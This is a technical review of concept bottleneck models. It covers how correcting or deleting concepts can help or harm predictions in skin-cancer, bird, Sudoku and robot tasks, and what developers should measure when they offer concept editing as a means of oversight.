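Users usually correct only some of a model's concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology a model with 22 concepts. When participants changed anything on a case, they changed 2.5 concepts on average. Such users never reach the right end of an intervention curve, where every concept has its true value.

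### Errors that cancel

Suppose that many colours should add 3 to the sum in the melanoma formula with a residual, σ(−2 + 2.5s + 2d + z). The concept predictor often mistakes patches of colour for irregular dots, which adds 2, so the residual only has to learn to add the remaining 1. On a melanoma with many colours and neither streaks nor dots, the model has s = 0, d = 1 and z = 1. The sum is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a correct diagnosis.

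A dermatologist notices that there are no dots and sets d to 0. The sum falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the model now classifies the lesion as benign. The dot score was 2 points too high and the residual 2 points too low. The correction fixed only the dot score, and the dermatologist has no way to fix the residual.

Errors in two named concepts can cancel in the same way, even without a residual. Suppose a melanoma has irregular streaks and no irregular dots, but the concept predictor labels the streaks as dots.

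| Corrected so far | s | d | Probability of melanoma | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Dots only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| Streaks only | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Correcting both concepts helps slightly. A dermatologist who corrects only the dots gets the wrong diagnosis. One who corrects the streaks first never does worse than the uncorrected model, although correcting the dots afterward raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.47.

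True information cannot hurt an ideal predictor on average, so when a true correction makes predictions worse, there must be another cause. The correction may delete useful information, as when the new value overwrites a streak score that also carried information about colours. Or the label predictor may handle the new combination of values badly because it adapted to the concept predictor's mistakes during training. An incomplete concept set makes both problems more likely, though not inevitable, because training then favours storing the missing information in the named scores or in a residual.

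### Skin images and unvoted birds

Shin and colleagues saw an early sign of this in SkinCon, a dataset of skin-disease images. Their model used 22 concepts to separate benign from malignant cases, with no residual pathway. When they trained the two parts of the model sequentially or jointly, correcting concepts raised the average error, regardless of the order of the corrections. For joint training, they tried four weights for the concept loss, from 0.01 to 5, and corrections did not reduce the error with any of them.

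They suspect that the concept list was too limited and that the models relied on leakage. The list cannot be the whole explanation, because independently trained models with the same 22 concepts did benefit from correction. The label predictors in those models had been trained on true concept values. The jointly trained models started with a low error, which rose when true values replaced their own concept scores.

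Shin and colleagues saw something similar on CUB when they used the annotations of individual photographs instead of the majority vote. Correcting concepts at random, or starting with the most uncertain ones, did not reduce the error. Even when they started with the concepts whose scores were furthest from the annotations, the error began to rise after about ten corrections. Some of those corrections were probably false, since the annotations are noisy.

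Ordinary test scores do not show which models will become less accurate when their concepts are corrected. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compares two jointly trained models on a small artificial task. Both predicted over 99% of concepts and about 99% of labels correctly. When every concept was corrected, one model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concepts, and the other was 30 percentage points less accurate. The paper treats a falling intervention curve as firm evidence of leakage in models without a residual, but warns that a rising curve does not rule leakage out.

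### A proof that harm has no upper limit

Verghese and colleagues construct an example to prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage do not make corrections safe. In the example, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, but a correction can still do arbitrarily large harm.

The example has one named concept C and one unnamed factor U. They are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is Y = C + bU, with b > 1. The concept predictor outputs Ĉ, which is wrong with probability p. The residual Z is 0 if Ĉ and U agree and 1 if they differ, so the label predictor can compute U from Z and the concept value it receives.

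Suppose b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, so the label is 1.

1. The concept predictor wrongly outputs 0. This agrees with U, so Z = 0.
2. The label predictor receives 0 and 0, infers that U is 0, and predicts 0. The squared error is 1.
3. A person corrects the concept to 1, and Z stays at 0.
4. The two values now differ, so the label predictor infers that U is 1 and predicts 11. The squared error is 100.

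Averaged over all cases, the squared error is p before correction and b²p afterwards, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. The harm has no limit because b can be arbitrarily large. Yet sufficiency fails only by the entropy of the concept predictor's mistakes, which is about 0.08 bits when p is 1%.

The harm can be arbitrarily large only in absolute terms. Correction does not change accuracy, because the predicted label is wrong in a share p of cases both before and after it. The harm grows with b because a larger b also increases the label's variance. Divided by that variance, (1 + b²)/4, the harm is always below 4p, which is 4% when the concept predictor is wrong 1% of the time. In this example, a small sufficiency gap requires a small p, so the harm is also small relative to the variance.

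The proof also assumes that the label predictor was fitted only to predicted concepts, not to corrected ones. Training the same model with L_int, the loss on fully corrected concepts, would favour a residual that stores U, and correction would then remove the error completely. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions are not enough to make corrections safe. It doesn't show that L_int fails, or how often trained models behave like the example.

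### Every order of five corrections

To study trained models, Verghese and colleagues first generated artificial data with five named concepts and 2, 5, 10 or 15 unnamed ones. The input was a noisy mixture of all the concepts, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of them, plus noise, exceeded zero. They varied the relative weight of the unnamed concepts between 0.1 and 0.9. The models were hybrids with five residual units. Five named concepts allow only 32 sets of corrections and 120 orders in which to make them, so they could test them all.

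Without protective training, 84% of the correction orders were harmful, and predictions got worse on average whether some or all of the concepts were corrected. Training with L_int made correcting all the concepts beneficial, but correcting only some of them still did harm. This is expected, because L_int only tests the model with all five concepts corrected.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each harmful step. During training, they choose a random set S of concepts to treat as already corrected, then a further concept i, and compute

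L_mono = E[ max(0, loss(S and i) − loss(S)) ],

where both losses are for a single training case. A correction that lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged costs nothing. One that raises the loss costs as much as the rise, so the step from "streaks only" to "both" in the melanoma table would cost 0.39. Testing every possible step would take too long with a long concept list, so they sample five per batch of training data.

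The penalty can change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept scores, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting the scores. When Verghese and colleagues removed this restriction, concept errors increased.

In the artificial task, adding the penalty to L_int reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The penalty alone was less effective than L_int at preventing full harm. At moderate weights, the two together changed label accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points.

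A label predictor could reduce the penalty to zero by ignoring the concepts, since no step would then be harmful. Some rises in loss are also legitimate. In the example with 1,000 lesions, a quarter of those with irregular streaks are benign, and a good model should predict a higher probability of malignancy when a doctor points out streaks on one of them. Training therefore also needs a reward for using true concept values, which L_int can provide.

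Full harm and the share of harmful orders increased with the weight of the unnamed concepts, but the largest partial harm did not. One possible reason is that more weight on the unnamed concepts meant less on the named ones. True values would then have brought a smaller benefit, which the same disruption was more likely to outweigh.

### Eighty lists of bird concepts

For a test on real images, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes. They scored the incompleteness of each set as

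Ω = (loss of a classifier given the 50 true concepts) / (loss of a classifier that knows only how common each species is).

The score runs from 0, where the concepts determine the species, to 1, where they give no information about it. The 80 sets scored between 0.60 and 0.86, so all of them left out a lot of information about the species. The classifier was linear, which may make the sets look less complete than they are.

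They trained three hybrids with 32 residual units on each set and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With no protective loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting them lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful state. Adding the step penalty cut this share to 51.4%. All three had an accuracy of about 78% before correction.

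The 91.2% figure sounds worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues count any rise in average loss greater than 0.00000001. If each correction were as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, independently of the others, the loss would rise above its starting point at some stage in roughly nine in ten orders of 49 corrections. So 91.2% is about what we would expect if corrections made no difference on average.

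The size of the harm is more informative. With L_int alone, the largest partial harm in the sampled orders averaged 0.0054, and the step penalty reduced it to 0.0004. A rise of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 0.600 to 0.597, which few users would notice. But the benefit of correcting all 50 concepts was only 0.0019, equivalent to raising that probability from 0.600 to 0.601. These models hardly responded to corrections in either direction, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much harm to expect from models that respond strongly.

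The "true" values again came from annotations of individual photographs. Noise in those annotations cannot explain the differences between the three kinds of training, but it may have contributed to the harm in each.

Less complete concept sets tended to show more harm. The relationship was clear but weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in Ω went with an increase of 0.13 standard deviations in full harm and 0.19 standard deviations in the share of harmful orders. Espinosa Zarlenga reports a related pattern, in which some leaky models barely responded to corrections on the 22-concept version of CUB but could respond when the concept list was complete.

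Averages over a whole test set can also hide harm to individual cases. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that raising the scores of concepts labelled as present increased accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 60.7% of the wrong predictions but made 9.9% of the right ones wrong, which works out to about 830 birds corrected and 440 made wrong.

### Testing the corrections people choose

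Simulations that correct concepts in random order are a poor guide to how often users would encounter this harm, because people correct what they can see and what they think matters, and then stop. Harm could be rarer than in the simulations if users start with the most serious mistakes, or more common if they fix only the more obvious of two errors that cancel each other out.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports such choices from two studies with 705 participants in total, some of whom could edit a model's six concepts. One task was to spot fraudulent emails, and the other was to tell two species of sparrow apart. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the right ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. About a third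 of those who could edit concepts never did.

Real edits therefore include both true and false values. If one displayed value in five were wrong, more than a third of the edits in the sparrow study would have replaced a correct value. Verghese and colleagues simulated only corrections that matched the annotations.

Participants answered more accurately on sparrows when they had edited a concept than when they had not (88% against 79%), but not on emails (82% against 83%). These figures measure the participants' final answers, so they do not show how often an edit made the model's own prediction worse. The models had no residual, and their label predictors had learned from true concept values, so they were among the designs least likely to be harmed by an edit.

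The dermatology study by Furby and colleagues comes closer to the right measurement. Participants' edits generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, while the accuracy of the model's diagnoses mostly stayed about the same or fell. But there is too little data to separate harm from chance, since only seven of the 12 participants made any edits, on about 32 cases in all, and nearly half of the edits were attempts to explore the model rather than correct it.

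A larger study could give experts several models with the same concept list, trained with and without L_int and the step penalty, and let them correct whatever they chose. After every edit, it would record whether the new value was true and whether the prediction went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Repeating the analysis with the same number of randomly chosen true corrections would show whether people's choices lead to the harmful states more or less often than random corrections do. Bogani and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could start by replaying those edits through models with a residual pathway.

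## What concept editing can and cannot do for oversight

Correcting a concept fixes a single case and leaves the model unchanged. Someone who finds that a model relies on the wrong evidence, such as the dark corners in some skin photographs, would rather change the model than correct its concepts one photograph at a time. They can change the weight the label predictor gives a concept, or delete the concept, with or without retraining the model.

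### Deleting a concept and rescaling the rest

Suppose, with invented numbers, that most melanomas in the training images had dark corners, and the model learned the formula σ(−2 + 2.5s + 2d + 3k), where k is the score for dark corners. An image of a harmless lesion with dark corners but no irregular streaks or dots gets a melanoma probability of 0.73. Setting the weight of k to zero lowers that probability to 0.12.

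Deleting the dark-corners weight leaves the probability at 0.50 for a melanoma with irregular dots and no dark corners, because its k was already zero. The model had relied on the corners and learned too small a weight for the dots. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also tried scaling up the remaining weights until they add up to the old total. In the example, that multiplies 2.5 and 2 by 1.67 and raises the melanoma's probability to 0.79. The scaling keeps the remaining weights in the same proportion to each other, and that proportion may also be wrong.

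Deleting a concept cannot raise the correction ceiling on data like the training data, because images that differed only in that concept now share the same concept profile. Deleting the dark-corners concept helps on data where dark corners are no longer linked to melanoma.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what else appears in them. In one task, every training image of a table also contained a dog, and no test image did. In ten tasks, the researchers knew which concept was at fault and deleted it for the affected class. In nine tasks, 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning chose what to delete. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy.

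| Who chose the deletions | Model | Unedited | Edited | Retrained on images like the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with rescaling | Concepts only | 65.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Researchers, with rescaling | With residual | 65.7% | 71.3% | 86.1% |
| Volunteers | Concepts only | 62.0% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| Volunteers | With residual | 64.2% | 73.6% | 85.6% |

The volunteers took 34 seconds per task on average and deleted between three and four concepts. They got nearly half the benefit of retraining without using any new images. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy by about two points, so the gain came from which concepts they chose. Each of the 30 volunteers improved accuracy on average, but only eight improved it in every task.

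The volunteers' figures cover only the affected class. A model can become more accurate on photographs of tables by calling more things tables, and these figures would not show the resulting loss of accuracy on other classes. The volunteers could also delete only what was on the list, so they could not correct a fault in an unnamed factor.

The evidence on residuals is mixed. When the researchers deleted the concept known to cause the errors, the model without a residual gained about nine points and the model with one gained about six. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the residual still held information about the deleted concept. In the volunteers' tasks, however, the two models gained almost the same amount.

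### Naming a fault in order to forbid it

If a fault comes from an unnamed factor, someone has to find and name that factor before they can delete it. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, did this for networks that diagnose skin cancer. For each image, they computed a heatmap of the regions that most affected the diagnosis. They grouped images with similar heatmaps and appearance, then looked through the groups and labelled what they saw. In a large public collection, they found groups of images with dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hairs and air pockets. On an artificial dataset, a network relied heavily on surgical markings but was still 100% accurate, so measuring its accuracy did not reveal the fault.

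To test whether they could remove such faults, they built five datasets from 3,576 real images. In each one, a single artefact appeared in every training image of one diagnosis, and the test images broke that link. Their model had a concept layer with 12 clinical concepts and the five artefacts. Instead of deleting a weight afterwards, they marked the artefact as forbidden and added a penalty during training. In simplified notation, the model minimises

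label error + λ Σ_j (∂ŷ/∂c_j)²,

where the sum runs over the forbidden concepts. The derivative ∂ŷ/∂c_j measures how much the prediction moves when the score for concept j changes slightly. The penalty pushes it towards zero, so the model has to find other evidence for the label while it is still learning.

For dark corners, accuracy on melanomas rose from 23% to 85%, and overall accuracy rose from 61% to 83%. For hairs, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The gain for each of the other three artefacts was less than four points. Deleting dark corners from a linear label predictor and rescaling the rest gave 57%, lower than the original network's 61%. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to damage to the benign class, a kind of harm that the volunteers' figures could not measure.

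### Removing concepts and retraining

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) compared deletion alone with two kinds of retraining. One is ordinary training on the original images. The other, called CBDebug, first changes the training data so that the deleted concept no longer predicts the label.

CBDebug uses the model's own scores for the deleted concepts to reweight examples. It makes a second copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between concept and label, and trains a classifier to tell the two copies apart. If η is the estimated probability that an example comes from the shuffled copy, the example gets the weight η/(1 − η). Suppose a dataset has equally many waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of each appear against their usual background. With a perfect classifier, a waterbird on water would get a weight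 of 0.53 and one on land a weight of 10. CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted backgrounds into images that fit the usual pattern, such as bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

Six people chose which concepts to remove from two kinds of model: the post-hoc model and PIP-Net, which uses typical image patches as its concepts. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, which on the bird task is the combination of bird and background that the model classifies least accurately.

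| Model and task | Original | Deletion only | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deletion helped PIP-Net slightly and made the post-hoc model worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the post-hoc model got worse because it had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and had relied on the background instead of most of the useful concepts. After ordinary retraining, the post-hoc model replaced the deleted backgrounds with others from its bank, including "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug did best in every row, but its result for the post-hoc model on birds varied by 16 points between sessions.

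Editing concepts can raise a model's accuracy on its worst group while lowering its average accuracy. When a language model chose the concepts to delete on a task with celebrity faces, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% and lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Somebody has to decide whether that trade is worth making, because the concepts don't show which accuracy matters more.

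### How deleted information returns through a residual

The models in Enouen and Galhotra's tests had no residual pathway. Deleting a concept is even less effective in a model that has one. Suppose the residual in the dark-corner example adds one more point to the sum whenever an image has dark corners. The harmless lesion then starts with a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Deleting the concept lowers the sum to −1 and the probability to 0.27, which is still more than twice the 0.12 it would get without the corners. Ordinary retraining on the same images pushes the residual to supply the missing three points, which could return the probability to 0.88. The model would then rely on dark corners as much as before, even though its concept list no longer included them.

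Reweighting the data should work better here, because dark corners stop predicting melanoma in the training set, so training no longer rewards the model for using them by any route. But reweighting requires scores for the unwanted factor, so it can't account for a background that nobody has named.

### Two failures with adequate concept lists

Skirzyński and colleagues isolated two limits on editing that are unrelated to missing concepts. In the robot task, knees count against one of the two types even though they appear in both, so an expert might reasonably insist that knees never count against that type. When Skirzyński and colleagues imposed this constraint, the weight on knees became zero.

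The constraint removed most of the benefit of human correction. Knees were the concept that most often needed correcting, and with the constraint, correcting every concept gained only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model. A developer who checked only uncorrected accuracy would have missed this loss and approved the edit. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and before any correction the constrained model did better than the original because it no longer depended on the knee score, which was no better than a guess.

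In the other test, models checked completed Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block contained every digit exactly once. A board is valid if and only if all 27 are true, so the list is complete and the ceiling is 100%. The models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided and could pass the rest to a person. Even when that person verified every concept, three of the four models still could not decide 38% to 49% of the boards they had passed to the person.

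This happened because the plain model's label predictor is a logistic regression that adds up 27 weighted terms, so a board that breaks two rules gets nearly the same sum as a valid one. On average, the plain model gave boards with two broken rules an 89% probability of being valid. A person who had found both broken rules would know the answer, but the model would still return the board to them undecided. The concept embedding model was more certain about such boards, and only 12% of those it had passed to a person stayed undecided.

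The obvious remedy for Sudoku is to write the known rule into the model instead of learning it. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this with 30% of the training labels flipped. The model with the written rule lost no accuracy, while the model with a learned label predictor lost about five points. Writing the label predictor by hand helped on Sudoku because the rule was true, but it hurt on the robots because the opinion about knees was only plausible.

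### Fixed questions put to a language model

The same structure now appears in commercial software. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a service in which a language model answers questions that have a limited set of possible answers. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the service can estimate the probability that a condition is true, choose from a list of options, or score an input against a rubric, and it takes up to 400 questions at once. One customer, Datadog, uses it to score the risk of commands that AI agents generate. Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026) notes that an earlier service, Jev, offers the same three question types.

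Skirzyński and colleagues point out that when a developer writes a rule that turns a language model's answers into an action, the whole system is a concept bottleneck model. The questions are the concepts and the rule is the label predictor, so the correction ceiling applies. Suppose a company lets an agent's command run unless it deletes files, sends data outside the company or needs administrator rights. A command that switches off logging does none of these, so it would run even after a person verified that the language model had answered all three questions correctly.

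Adding a fourth question is much easier than adding a concept to a medical dataset, because the language model can answer it immediately, but someone still has to check a sample of the answers to find out how accurate they are. Using a hand-written rule with fixed cut-offs also avoids the risk that a trained label predictor will learn to exploit leakage. That risk returns if the developer instead trains a classifier on the answer probabilities.

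Such a system restricts only the decision to allow the command. The agent that wrote the command is an ordinary language model, and the three questions don't explain why the agent wrote it.

Language models can also act as overseers, but their average accuracy is a poor guide to how much their corrections help. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model. Both gave the right value for about 80% of concepts, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the gain from perfect correction, while the language model's recovered 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly, whereas the language model was guessing about knees, where correction mattered most. When the two exchanged only their answers about knees, their results reversed.

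### Editing features inside a language model

A developer can also put a concept layer inside a language model. When the task has only a few possible labels, such as sorting news articles by topic, the layer works much as it does for images. Stammer and colleagues applied their method to two such text tasks. A model that writes text is harder to restrict to a list of concepts, because its next word can depend on almost anything in the conversation. No list is likely to cover all of that, so a fluent model with a concept layer will probably need a residual pathway, with the weaknesses that brings.

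The alternative is to leave the model as it is and edit the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in it. The autoencoder approximates the model's activations a as a sum of known directions:

a = Σ_j f_j d_j + e.

Here d_j is the direction for feature j, f_j is how strongly the feature is active, and e is the remainder that the dictionary of features doesn't reproduce. Deleting feature j means subtracting f_j d_j. The editor must then either keep or discard e. Keeping it preserves the model's other abilities, but e may contain traces of the deleted feature, which can still affect the model's answers. Discarding it removes those traces along with everything else the dictionary missed, which can change answers unrelated to the edit.

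Stammer and colleagues measure a related gap when they rebuild a black-box classifier from such features. They compute the explained variance, 1 − var(R)/var(Y), where Y is the classifier's output and R is the part that the selected features miss. As they add features, the explained variance approaches a limit set by the dictionary. If the limit were 0.8, a fifth of the variance in the classifier's output would lie outside any weighted sum of the features. An overseer couldn't tell from the percentage alone whether that fifth was unimportant or contained the fault they were looking for.

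Koh and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even if some combination of a network's neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. A sparse autoencoder at least provides a direction to subtract. But other features may overlap with the one the editor deletes, much as "water" stood in for the deleted backgrounds in the bird task.

### What an overseer can infer

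If an overseer corrects a concept and the prediction changes as expected, the model evidently uses that concept for that input. It may still rely mostly on other information, as the ordinary residual model did on CUB.

If deleting a concept raises accuracy on new images, the concept was influencing predictions and lowering accuracy on those images. To check whether the influence is gone, the overseer can compare predictions on images that differ only in the deleted factor, such as the same lesion with and without dark corners. If the prediction still changes, the information is reaching it by another route.

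A failed edit is harder to interpret. When Yan and colleagues stopped their model from using air pockets, its accuracy on melanomas rose only from 56% to 60%, and they suggest that air pockets may not be an important confounder. But a model that did not use air pockets would probably have been more accurate before the edit on test images that lacked the link between air pockets and diagnosis. After the edit, overall accuracy on that dataset was 62%, compared with 75% to 83% on the other four. Its lesions may have been harder to classify, or the edit may not have fixed the fault because other concepts carried the same information.

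An overseer can narrow down the cause of a failed correction by holding the residual at its average value and repeating the edit. If the prediction now changes, the residual was masking the concept's effect. If it doesn't, the label predictor may be at fault, as on Sudoku, or the concept may not matter for that case.

When all the concepts look right, the overseer can rule out only one kind of error, a wrong concept value. How much reassurance this gives depends on the case. Among the 1,000 invented lesions, the best possible prediction is wrong for 5% of those with neither irregular streaks nor irregular dots, and for 40% of those with streaks but no dots. A doctor who has confirmed that both scores are correct should trust a diagnosis in the first group far more than one in the second, but can't learn this from the scores alone.

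### What developers should report

These results suggest that anyone who offers concept editing as a means of oversight should publish more than accuracy and a rising intervention curve.

| Figure to report | What it helps detect |
|---|---|
| Correction ceiling, with the number of cases per profile | Errors that no true concept value can remove |
| Accuracy after full correction | A label predictor or residual that wastes true values |
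| Both accuracies by subgroup and by concept profile | Faults that an average hides |
| Share of predictions that change when the residual is held constant | Influence that no named concept controls |
| Number of predictions that people reject, and how often they are right | Errors that concept editing did not reach |

The subgroups should include cases where a suspected shortcut and the label disagree, such as waterbirds on land, and patient groups that are poorly represented in the training data. When Yan and colleagues forbade a skin-disease model to use the concept "dark skin", its AUC on the darkest skin tones rose from 0.58 to 0.60, compared with 0.69 on medium tones. The overall AUC of 0.65 does not show that difference.

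Developers should repeat all these measurements after every edit to the model. The constraint on knees improved accuracy without corrections, and the damage was visible only in the accuracy after full correction.

The case in the last row of the table requires a control that many concept bottleneck models lack. A dermatologist who sees a melanoma with neither streaks nor dots needs a way to reject the model's diagnosis without entering a false concept value. Sending uncertain cases to a person, as some customers of OpenAI's service do, isn't enough, because the model may be confident even when it has no concept for the lesion's important feature. A separate reject button keeps the concept record accurate. It also collects the cases in which every concept was right but the diagnosis was wrong, and developers should look there for the next concept to add.

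### The value of partial control

Even with these limits, a supporter of concept editing can prefer a model that people can partly correct to one they can only accept or overrule. The Sudoku results support this view. With a target of 99% accuracy, the black-box network decided 3% of the clearly legible boards, while every concept-based model decided more than half without help. Verifying up to three concepts on each remaining board raised the share decided by the plain concept-based model from 80% to 84%. The MetaShift volunteers also took half a minute each to improve models they knew little about.

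This argument is good as long as the people in charge know which part they control. Partial control becomes a hazard when a doctor finds two scores correct and assumes the diagnosis has been checked too. The measurements above make this mistake easier to avoid. A clinic that knows its model's error rate for each concept profile can send every lesion with streaks and no dots to a dermatologist, even if nobody identifies the missing concept.
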